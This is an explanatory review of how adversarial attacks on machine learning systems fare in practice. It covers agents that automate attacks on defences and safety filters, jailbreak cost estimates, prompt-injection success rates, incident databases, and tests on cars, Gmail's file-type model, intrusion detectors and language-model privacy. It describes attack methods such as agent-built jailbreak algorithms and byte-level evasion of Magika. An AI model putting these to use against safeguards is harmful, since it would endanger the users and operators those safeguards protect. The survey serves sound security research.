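In one test, an agent received the code of a defended image classifier, 1,000 images and a limit on how far it could change each one. The agent had to write and run an attack and return the altered images. The attack succeeded if the classifier's accuracy on those images fell below half its normal accuracy, so no human or model had to judge the result.

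The benchmark has 75 defences. Of these, 24 come from a self-study course of published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse. The other 51 are research code. To find them, Carlini and colleagues searched over 600,000 papers and picked out 211 suitable ones with public code. They could get the code from only 46 to run, mostly because the rest used outdated software or lacked instructions.

| Attacker | Teaching exercises broken | Research code broken |
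|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Success on exercises poorly predicted success on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to process images in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and successfully attacked 11. No model in the first round of tests broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library.

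Attacks using Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only $0.51 per defence, or about $4 for each research defence it broke. This excludes the researchers' work in designing the agent, which was essential because general-purpose coding agents broke nothing. Carlini and colleagues warn that a success on the benchmark doesn't definitively refute a defence, because they may not have run each one with its best settings.

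The highest scores date from July 2025. Anthropic has since released Opus 5, so they probably understate what agents can now do.

Later, *Claudini* (2026) gave agents the more ambitious task of inventing better attack algorithms for language models. An agent read the existing algorithms and their scores, wrote a new version, tested it within a fixed computing budget and repeated the process, mostly without human help. Against a safety filter that OpenAI had released publicly, the agents' best algorithm had an 80% success rate on 40 new harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best of 33 published algorithms. Against Meta SecAlign, the agents' best algorithm succeeded every time, while the best earlier one succeeded 82% of the time even after automated tuning.

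The agents had few original ideas. Most of their gains came from combining and tuning published methods, and agents that started with only one older method did much worse. A published attack can therefore contribute to stronger attacks even if nobody uses it directly. All the algorithms needed white-box access, so an attacker could use them directly only on models whose parameters are available, such as the two in these tests.

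### What cheaper labour does to the sceptics' argument

Apruzzese and colleagues complained that researchers count an attack's queries but ignore the human work behind it. If AI agents take over that work, attackers could pay for computing instead of much of the human labor.

In the earlier fraudster example, the optimized attack had to cost less than 520 to be a better choice than the crude trick. It cost 600, of which 550 went into building the tool. If an agent cut the building cost by about 15%, the optimized attack would become the better choice, even against a single target. Cheaper labour would save much less on the crude trick, which cost only 20 to begin with.

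This weakens the sceptics' premise about cost, but other obstacles remain. An agent can't query a system that has blocked its account, and even a cheap attack is useless if it doesn't get the attacker what they want.

Agents also make it easier to attack the software around a machine learning model, so an attacker might ignore the model itself. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether agents could turn known flaws in ordinary software into working attacks. With standard defences switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, each with a two-hour limit. Switching the defences on reduced the success rates substantially but not to zero.

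Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. *Claudini* proposes an automated search for attacks as the minimum test for any new defence, and a company can run such a search before releasing a system. This helps only if the company can then fix the weaknesses the search finds.

### Possible attacks and likely ones

Worst-case tests can be useful even when there is no attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that small changes can make even a model that outperforms people do no better than random guessing, and treats resistance to such changes as a measure of progress in machine learning. Rando and colleagues want every paper to say whether it studies a real vulnerability or a scientific question. A paper on a scientific question may be valuable without being a warning to anyone who runs a product.

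Even when a vulnerability is real, a worst-case test shows what an expert could do but doesn't measure how many attackers will do it. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

Suppose 99 of every 100 attackers reuse old attacks, and one expert designs a new attack for the target. Without a filter, all of them would succeed. A filter stops 90% of the old attacks but never stops the expert. If every successful attack does the same damage, the filter prevents 89% of the loss. If the expert does 100 times as much damage as each other attacker, it prevents only 45%. A cheap filter is worth buying in both cases, but in the second the company still bears most of the loss and needs another defense against the expert.

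Defences that an expert can beat may also differ greatly in how much they cost to beat. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably getting four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, and Grok for $24 in its weakest area. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) below an estimated $14,000. Someone who expects to gain $1,000 could profit from attacking the first pair but not the second. Cost is a weaker deterrent if attackers can share a universal jailbreak, because only one of them has to pay for it.

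Attacks are also more likely to succeed when attackers can retry. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a test in which strong prompt injection attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time. So some targets must have been much harder than others, and retrying didn't help much against those.

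A more recent model did far better, although the two tests may not be comparable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post says that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, but that defences against specific cases are getting much better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says of safeguards in general that experts and attack programs still get past them consistently, but that developers have made this take significantly more effort.

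Rando and colleagues would describe this as progress in the average case. They think developers have barely improved the worst case, and that rare successes become more dangerous as models become more capable. Scale also matters because, if the 2.0% rate held outside the benchmark, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 companies' assistants could expect to succeed against about 20.

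## What attackers have been seen doing to machine learning systems

If the economic argument is right, attackers of machine learning systems should mostly use tricks that take little effort. Testing this requires a collection of real attacks, which few researchers have. Apruzzese and colleagues got theirs from a cybersecurity company that runs a detector for phishing pages, which imitate the login pages of well-known websites to steal people's passwords.

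### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

The detector examines screenshots of pages using several image classifiers with different jobs, such as recognising logos, comparing pages visually and finding the forms where visitors type. Together they give each page a phishing score. The system automatically blocks or allows pages with clear scores and sends uncertain ones to a human analyst, whose verdicts also help to improve the system.

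Apruzzese and colleagues searched the pages that the phishing detector was uncertain about, since an attacker's changes might have caused the uncertainty. They limited the search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 screenshots before they had found 100 pages that could be adversarial examples. The rest had confused the detector for other reasons, such as a new logo or the changing backgrounds that Netflix uses.

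They then worked out what the makers of the 100 pages had done.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Adding duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Adding a background pattern | 8 |
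| Disguising login words, for example as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name.

Cropping, blurring, stretching and masking make the text in a picture, usually the company name in a logo, harder for software to read, but people can still read it. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades. A login page still works if it looks slightly ugly, just as a pirated boxing match is still watchable after it has been cropped.

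On the five-level scale, these pages count as attempts in the wild. The tricks led a commercial detector to give the pages uncertain scores, but an uncertain score only sends a page to an analyst. The researchers didn't measure how many people typed in a password.

None of the tricks requires a gradient, but Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't rule out that an attacker had computed one. A phisher who blurs a logo until it looks fuzzy but readable may well upload nearly the same picture as one who trains a substitute for the detector and calculates which amount of blur lowers the score most. Apruzzese and colleagues mention two papers on forensic methods that might eventually tell such pictures apart.

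They think attackers are unlikely to have used gradients because simpler methods worked and took less effort. This is reasonable, but it assumes that attackers choose the easier method, so the study can't independently prove that they do. The lack of feedback is a better reason. To see the detector's verdict, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. That makes rapid queries impossible, though it wouldn't stop a transfer attack.

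Inspecting screenshots by eye is also more likely to find visible tricks. A logo with small optimized changes would look normal, so the researchers could have caught it only by noticing that the detector was uncertain for no apparent reason.

Illicit advertisers use similarly simple methods to alter pictures. Yuan and colleagues (2019) studied sexual images that advertisers had distorted to get past filters for explicit content. Viewers could easily see the distortions, but the pictures only had to remain attractive to customers.

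### What the incident databases contain

To look beyond phishing, Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI that held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The low numbers may partly reflect vocabulary, since most of the reports are journalism and a reporter covering a fraud has little reason to use either term.

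The database has since more than tripled. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents as of March 2026. However, the kinds of attack in the database don't seem to have changed much. Hoffmann (2025) studied several hundred of the incidents in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* and concluded that most recorded attacks on AI systems were still experiments that did no real harm. In one, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal phone numbers from its training data. In another, they found flaws that could make a Tesla on autopilot veer into oncoming traffic. These are tests of production systems, the third level of evidence.

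The attacks that did contribute to harm were often jailbreaks. Hoffmann reports that criminals who want a language model to write malware or phishing emails use dozens of prompting strategies to get round its refusals.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the same database by type of risk, attributes 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% across the full dataset. The rise is mostly in crimes committed with AI and is little evidence of a surge in attacks on AI systems. Of the 426 incidents in the malicious actors category, 329 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. In a typical scam of this kind, the criminal uses a model to clone a voice or write a message, and the model works as designed.

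Other totals mix vulnerabilities with incidents. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one analysis that counted 500 "adversarial attacks", but its data came from a collection of model vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability can exist without anyone exploiting it. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two. It defines an AI security incident as an event that compromises an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and leads to harm, such as injury or property damage, so a failed attack doesn't count.

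A comparison of nine databases, with counts from July 2026, shows how much the number of incidents depends on what counts as one. The largest, which the OECD maintains, has over 16,600 entries, but it also covers ethical problems and crimes committed with AI. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 incidents, even though it combines earlier reports with new ones the researchers gathered themselves. Many of the 32 happened because someone had neglected standard security or privacy practice.

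In the most recent assessment, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (September 2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues write that the field still has few documented incidents in operational systems. They say attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, and haven't yet used optimized attacks on a large scale. The paper's 25 authors include researchers at Microsoft and IBM, so it is a useful check on whether experts know of anything that would overturn the earlier findings.

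For the claim about attackers' preferences, though, Pustozerova and colleagues cite two older papers, the one with the phishing study and the one with the 32 incidents, rather than a new count. They also note that the contributors don't necessarily endorse every part of the paper.

### What practitioners describe

In 2020 the consulting firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. It asked them whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, and invited those who said yes to describe what happened.

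Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes. Eight of them had seen it happen more than four times. But only five of the 24 described attacks on machine learning. Six described data breaches, which the researchers assumed had nothing to do with a model. Four described ordinary security problems, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine wrote nothing or too little to interpret.

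Three of the five described evasion. One of them said that job seekers spammed a hiring system to find out what worked, and the other two described recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The remaining two described poisoning. One was vague, but the other said that a partner company's employees, who labelled training data, feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work.

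Research papers seldom consider attackers like the labellers, who attacked by doing their job badly. They already had access to the training data, didn't need to know anything about the model and weren't trying to make money.

Another case came up in the answers to a later question. Users of a service with automatic abuse and spam filters tried different comments to see which were blocked, then told each other what they had learned. This is a black-box attack in which a crowd makes the queries by hand. Each person needs only a few queries, which would make the probing harder to notice than thousands from one account.

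Practitioners can also mistake an accident for an attack. One respondent's malware detector got worse after a badly configured filter caused a single family of malware to dominate its training data. This looked like poisoning.

The survey suggests that attacks on machine learning happen but are much less common than Gartner predicted. The rate is imprecise because people interested in the subject may be overrepresented in the sample. Grosse and colleagues recruited many participants through online communities, including one for a software toolkit that defends models against attacks. Nearly 29% of participants said they knew about adversarial machine learning. Half thought an attack on their systems in the next 12 months was unlikely, and 17% thought it was likely.

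Some practitioners had good reasons to feel safe. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data, and people dismissed evasion for much the same reason. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), based on a later survey of 271 practitioners, supports them, suggesting that practitioners often worry little because companies give outsiders little access to their models.

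A newer figure seems to contradict this. In *AI-related types of incidents reported by organizations in the past two years*, Wanyoike (2025) cites data from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* that put "adversarial attacks" at 56%, the highest share of any type of incident that organisations reported.

The 56% could be a share of all organisations, which would be alarming, or only of those that had some kind of AI incident. If only one organisation in ten had an incident, 56% of them would be 5.6% of the total. Respondents may also understand "adversarial attack" very broadly. If Grosse and colleagues had not asked for descriptions, they could have reported only the 17.3% who said yes, nearly five times the 3.6% who described an attack on machine learning.

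### Cases closer to the published attacks

A few real incidents resemble attacks in the research literature. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, mention three of them as evidence that the threat to companies is real. Two come from Hoffmann's review, although she classifies them as misuse of AI rather than attacks on it. The third is the tax fraud from Raff and colleagues' case review.

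| Case | Who reports it | Method | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals passed a Chinese government tax system's face check | Raff and colleagues | Deepfakes | Harm in the wild ($77 million) |
| Attackers impersonated people to the face recognition system of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company | Mink and colleagues | Unspecified evasion | At least an attempt in the wild |
| Attackers made the malware scanning service VirusTotal label harmless files as malware | Mink and colleagues | Unspecified poisoning | At least an attempt in the wild |
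| Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages | Mink and colleagues | Talking to it | Harm in the wild |
| Antisemitic groups got offensive pictures to the top of Google's image results | Hoffmann | Misleading labels | Harm in the wild |
| Trolls got TikTok to remove posts by members of minority groups | Hoffmann | Mass complaints | Harm in the wild |

The tax fraud is the only one of these cases with a known financial loss, and it is a borderline example of an adversarial attack. Researchers who attack face recognition often try to make a model confuse two people, as the printed patch on a hat does. A good deepfake of a taxpayer looks like the taxpayer, so the system may have matched the faces correctly. Its mistake was accepting the video as a live person. Apruzzese and colleagues exclude deepfakes from their study because these attacks use machine learning rather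 than target it.

The last three attacks in the table worked because the systems accepted material from the public. The image search matched the words in a query to the words next to each picture, so the groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller". No such product existed, so no genuine pictures competed with theirs. For a popular search term, the same number of pictures would probably have had no visible effect.

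On TikTok, enough complaints could get a post removed automatically, even if it broke no rules. Creators could appeal, but penalties grew with the number of complaints. Both attacks achieved what a poisoning attack aims for, with few resources and no knowledge of the model's parameters, though neither is strictly poisoning because Hoffmann doesn't describe any change to a model's training data.

Malware is harder to judge. Bieringer and colleagues include bypassed malware detectors in a list of attacks that can affect real systems, but the case they cite is an entry in a vulnerability database. Researchers carried out the best-known example, the attack on Cylance's antivirus product. Criminals routinely get malware past scanners, often with the packers described earlier, so an analyst who finds a new file that a scanner missed has little reason to suspect an optimized attack and would probably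 not look for one.

Copying a language model through its interface may be the published attack closest to practical use. In 2026, AI laboratories alleged that outsiders had done this to their models on a large scale. If so, attackers have at least attempted it on real systems, using the basic method described in research papers on model extraction.

The economic argument would predict that attackers copy models. One practitioner in the 2022 survey pointed out that large networks are very expensive to train, which makes a copy valuable, and that collecting a model's answers takes little skill. The method used in research is therefore also an easy one for attackers. Their copy doesn't need to be exact, only good enough to use or sell.

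The evidence is weaker than for the tax fraud. The accusations come from the alleged victims, companies that have a commercial interest in stopping competitors and are usually the only ones with the query records. Someone copying a model is also hard to distinguish from a heavy user, since each question may look like one an ordinary customer would ask.

### What the record leaves out

Most of the nine databases that Bieringer and colleagues compared rely on media articles rather than reports from the affected organisations. Hoffmann warns that this favours incidents that attract attention. A chatbot's racist posts are public, but a bank that finds a weakness in its fraud model can fix it without telling anyone.

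A company that has been attacked also has reasons to stay silent, because describing the attack may embarrass it and help the next attacker. Even in an anonymous survey, nine of the 24 people who had seen a circumvention didn't describe it clearly, and one person the researchers approached declined to take part because of confidentiality. Of the nine databases, only the one with 32 incidents uses anonymous reports. Grosse and colleagues found that published accounts often omit so much about the company and its AI system that nobody can study the attackers' motives.

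Other victims don't know they were attacked, because an attack that fools a detector completely raises no alert. These missed attacks can distort comparisons between methods as well as the total count. Suppose phishers put up 1,000 crude pages and 1,000 optimized ones, and the detector is uncertain about 10% of the crude pages but only 1% of the optimized ones. An analyst who reviews the uncertain pages will find 100 crude pages and 10 optimized ones, and may conclude that crude attacks are ten times as common.

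Few companies seem to monitor their models for such attacks. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, none of whom reported doing so, and almost none had tested a model against such attacks before release. Mink and colleagues therefore think that the known cases may understate the true number. They may be right, although many of the people they interviewed built models for tasks such as forecasting sales or estimating house prices, where most criminals would have little to gain from an attack.

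Bieringer and colleagues expect more first-hand reports of attacks once the EU's AI Act makes reporting compulsory. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems applies from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises an AI agent gradually may go unnoticed for longer, and the company may have deleted the evidence by then.

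## How laboratory attacks fare against deployed products

Few companies look for attacks on their models, so the record of real attacks can't show how well published attacks would work. Researchers can test this more directly by trying published attacks on products, as they have with attacks involving road signs and email attachments. Product tests are rarer for network intrusion detection, privacy attacks and poisoning, where the main evidence comes from comparing what an attack needs with what an attacker could realistically get.

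### Road signs

In the Tesla attack mentioned earlier, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab put small stickers on a road surface in 2019. They showed that such an attack could work on a real car, but they tested only one manufacturer's. Two later papers on fooling sign recognition each report tests on only one model of commercial vehicle.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large comparison. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. These cars read signs with a camera behind the windscreen and show them to the driver. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, so there were five functions to attack.

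They tested hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign make the car miss it. They chose the three published attacks of this kind that had already transferred from one model to another in physical tests. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. They computed stickers for each attack on two substitute models, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute and function. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine. Without stickers, the cars recognised the signs every time.

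| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only two combinations succeeded, both against the same car's stop sign recognition, and each worked on all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The laboratory results were also a poor guide to which attack to choose. The attack with the best record, which had once fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle, failed on every car.

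Three drives are weak evidence about any one combination, because an attack that works on 20% of drives would fail three times in a row about half the time. But all 84 drives across the other 28 combinations failed, which makes it very unlikely that a 20% success rate was typical.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. They included the fifth brand to keep the other four anonymous.

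### What a car's memory does to the success rate

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign every time. The researchers call this spatial memorization. Once a car has detected a sign, it stores the sign and its position until it has driven past.

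A hiding attack on such a car has to work for the whole approach, because one detection is enough to defeat it. Suppose the approach consists of $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and the attack works in stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j$$

An appearing attack, which makes the car see a sign that isn't there, benefits from the same memory because it only has to work once. Its chance of success is

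$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

A hiding attack must work in every stretch of distance, while an appearing attack has to work in only one. With five stretches and an independent 50% chance in each, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the appearing attack about 97%. Attack papers usually report the average over all distances, which would be 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied the first formula to white-box versions of the three attacks, using success rates they had measured at distances of up to 30 metres. The average rates of 57%, 87% and 48% fell to 7%, 45% and 5%. The attack that fell to 5% had hidden the sign only 3% of the time between 15 and 20 metres, which was enough to make its overall rate low. These figures are calculations from laboratory models, not measurements on cars. They also assume that success in one stretch is independent of success in the others,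 but a sticker that fools the model at 20 metres is probably more likely than usual to fool it at 18, so the true rates may be higher.

Under the formula, hiding a sign was also harder in the car park tests than it would be in ordinary traffic. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but under 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, a sticker that works 80% of the time in each one-second stretch would hide the sign on 0.7% of approaches at the test speed and on 44% at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues drove slowly for safety, so the attack's success rate on a real road remains unknown.

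Memory can't explain all the failures either, since the one car without it withstood all six attacks on its stop sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The stickers may have failed on some cars because those cars' models were too different from the substitute models.

The team also didn't try appearing attacks, which use a fake sign, on the four cars. By the team's formula, the appearing version of the 2019 attack would succeed 64% of the time on laboratory models that the attacker hadn't trained against, compared with 12% for the hiding version. The 6.67% result is therefore for the harder of the two attacks, and an appearing attack might do considerably better.

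### Gmail's attachment scanner

Unlike carmakers, which keep their models secret, Google has published Magika, a model Gmail uses to identify an attachment's file type. Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures of known malware. Magika and some older tools then identify the file type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF may go to a scanner that can't detect that it is malicious.

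Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked this step with Gmail's permission. They sent test files through Gmail and found that it behaved like the published version of Magika. Gmail was in fact using the same parameters, so anyone who downloaded Magika had white-box access to a part of Gmail, which scans billions of emails a day.

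Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers used gradients to find which of these bytes to change. When they did not require the file to still open, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time.

They then changed only parts of a file that don't affect how it works, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. For seven common formats, they reached 90% by changing 13 bytes and 100% with no limit on the number of bytes. The attack needed only a few more bytes when it had to produce a real file, a requirement that rules out many laboratory attacks. However, the files in their final demonstration were the only ones they checked to confirm that the malware still worked.

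The 90% is the success rate against Magika alone, and getting malware through Gmail required further steps. The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, and altered it to fool the older file-type tools as well. They also removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail seems to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The file reached a second account they controlled and opened normally on Ubuntu Linux, but on some other systems the recipient might have to restore the ending first. This was a single proof of concept, so nobody knows how often the whole attack would work.

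Sceptics usually object that attackers have an easier alternative. Nasr and colleagues think this case is an exception, because changing 13 bytes takes much less work than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. Their argument is plausible for an attacker who already has a PDF that passes the signature check and a victim who will open a file with no extension. Those requirements probably exclude most mass campaigns.

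### How Google made the attack harder

Google's first option was to keep the published model and run a slightly different one in Gmail. Retraining Magika from a different random starting point cut the success rate of a 10-byte attack from 90% to 35%. But an attacker can also retrain Magika, and when the researchers trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate rose back towards its original level. Changing the model's architecture, or which parts of the file it reads, also failed against an attacker with enough computing power.

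Adversarial training against 10-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. An email provider that handles billions of files can't easily accept that loss.

The defence Google adopted scrambles each 16-byte block of the input with one round of AES, a standard cipher, before the model reads it. One round preserves enough of the patterns Magika relies on for it to work, whereas the full cipher, which has at least ten rounds, would destroy them. After scrambling, a change to one input byte alters others in ways that depend on a secret key. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

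These figures show that Google made small changes much less effective, but malware authors can make larger ones. By the researchers' count, most common formats leave more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes free. Even random changes can fool the new version if there are enough of them, and the defence doesn't stop an attacker who steals the key or can make a very large number of queries. The researchers said they aimed only to stop Magika being the weakest part of the system.

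### Network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system watches traffic and alerts a company's security staff when something looks like an attack. Systems that use machine learning usually describe each connection by features such as its duration, the number of packets and the gaps between them. Most published attacks edit these values directly. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026; draft first posted in 2023) explains why the edited values often describe traffic that could not exist.

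Some features can take only certain values. A flag is either 0 or 1, some protocol numbers have no protocol assigned to them, and a packet can't have a negative length. Other features depend on the target's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. The attacker could change the destination address, but that would send the traffic to the wrong machine.

Features also depend on one another. Suppose a connection has 11 packets with one-second gaps, so it lasts 10 seconds. An optimizer might find that the detector would miss the connection if it lasted 12 seconds and the average gap were 0.8 seconds. No such connection can exist with 11 packets, because ten gaps of 0.8 seconds add up to only 8 seconds. The attacker could send five more packets to make the two values consistent, but the detector may react to the higher packet count.

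Even if the attacker finds a valid combination, the packets must still reach the target and carry out the attack. Routers and servers discard packets with faulty headers, and changing a packet's contents may disable the attack it carries. elShehaby and Matrawy report that existing papers seldom check whether the altered traffic is still harmful.

An outside attacker also can't see the detector's alerts, which go only to the company's staff. The two researchers looked for published attacks that would work without queries and discussed three. One adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets, which requires no knowledge of the detector but can make the traffic easier to spot. In another, the attacker tries to infer the detector's behaviour from response times and processor use, which also vary for unrelated reasons. In the third, the attacker trains a substitute detector on traffic recorded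 by infected machines, but the attack's designers gave the attacker half of the target's training data.

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested what happens when the owner retrains the detector every day. They built three detectors on a public dataset from 2018 and attacked them with full knowledge of the current model. Accuracy fell sharply. The next day, after retraining, attacks computed on the old model had much less effect, and all three detectors were back above 90%.

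This is encouraging for defenders, but the attacker in the experiment did not anticipate retraining. The Gmail researchers also found that an attack on one version of Magika often failed on a retrained one, until they optimized it against several versions at once. An attacker who expected daily retraining could try the same thing. The retraining experiment also covered only three days, and its attacks edited features instead of packets.

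In a second draft, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), the same researchers compared about 2,200 configurations of a detector. A network with one hidden layer, about 30 features and the common ReLU activation function resisted attacks better than deeper networks with adversarial training. They attribute part of its advantage to ReLU's gradient being zero for negative inputs, which gives the attack less information to use. However, Athalye and colleagues had shown that a missing gradient can hide a weakness without removing it, and the draft tests only gradient-based attacks.

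Neither draft includes a commercial detector. Their case against the published attacks is based on the structure of network traffic and on who can see the alerts. This is a good reason to doubt results obtained by editing features, but it doesn't show how a real product would respond to an attacker who pads packets or slows down a connection by hand.

### Membership inference against language models

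The simplest version of membership inference, which checks whether a model's error on a record is unusually low, works poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested existing attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the attacks barely beat random guessing in most settings.

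They give two reasons. Language models train on a huge dataset and make only a few passes over most of it, so a single document leaves little trace. The boundary between members and non-members is also fuzzy. If a news article wasn't in the training data but ten articles quoting most of it were, the model may respond to it much as it would to a member.

Some other papers had reported much better results, but many used documents from before the model's training cutoff as members and later ones as non-members. An attack could then score well by recognising recent topics or wording, without detecting whether a document was in the training data.

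In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether the attacks were failing because they were too weak. They used LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks, which trains many copies of the target, called reference models, each on a different random half of a large pool of documents. Any given document is therefore in the training data of about half the reference models. The attacker measures every reference model's error on the document, then checks whether the target's error fits better with those of the models trained on it or those of the models that weren't.

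The measure of success was AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. With 128 reference models per target, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 for models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over the recommended amount of text. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved AUC by 0.2% in a test on one model.

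Repetition helped much more. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. A company that fine-tunes a model by training it repeatedly on a few thousand customer records may therefore face a greater risk than the original model's developer, although Hayes and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning.

To use LiRA, an attacker must know the target's architecture and training method, have similar data, see the model's error on a chosen text and pay to train over a hundred copies. For a leading commercial model, even one copy would be too expensive for nearly everyone. The experiment was meant to find the limit of what cheaper attacks could achieve, and for ordinary training that limit seems low. But the largest model tested had only a billion parameters, and the risk didn't rise or fall steadily with size, so the result may not hold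 for much larger models.

Attackers can do better if they have many documents that were either all in the training data or all left out. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) combines weak signals from many passages and reports the first successful attacks of this kind on language models. If an attack had an AUC of 0.55 on single documents, and its scores were independent and normally distributed, averaging the scores of 100 documents would raise the AUC to about 0.90.

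This helps a publisher find out whether a developer trained on its archive, but not a blackmailer interested in one person's medical record. A model can also leak training data even when membership attacks on it work poorly. ChatGPT revealed phone numbers under a different kind of attack, which makes a model repeat its training text, and Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how vulnerable a document was to the two kinds of attack.

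### Poisoning

Most early poisoning papers assumed that the attacker could alter at least a tenth of the training data, which few outsiders could do at a company. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, the survey of 271 practitioners mentioned earlier, cites a review in which 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered between 10% and 30% of the training set and the other three altered more. Backdoor papers altered somewhat less, with 12 of 32 below 10%.

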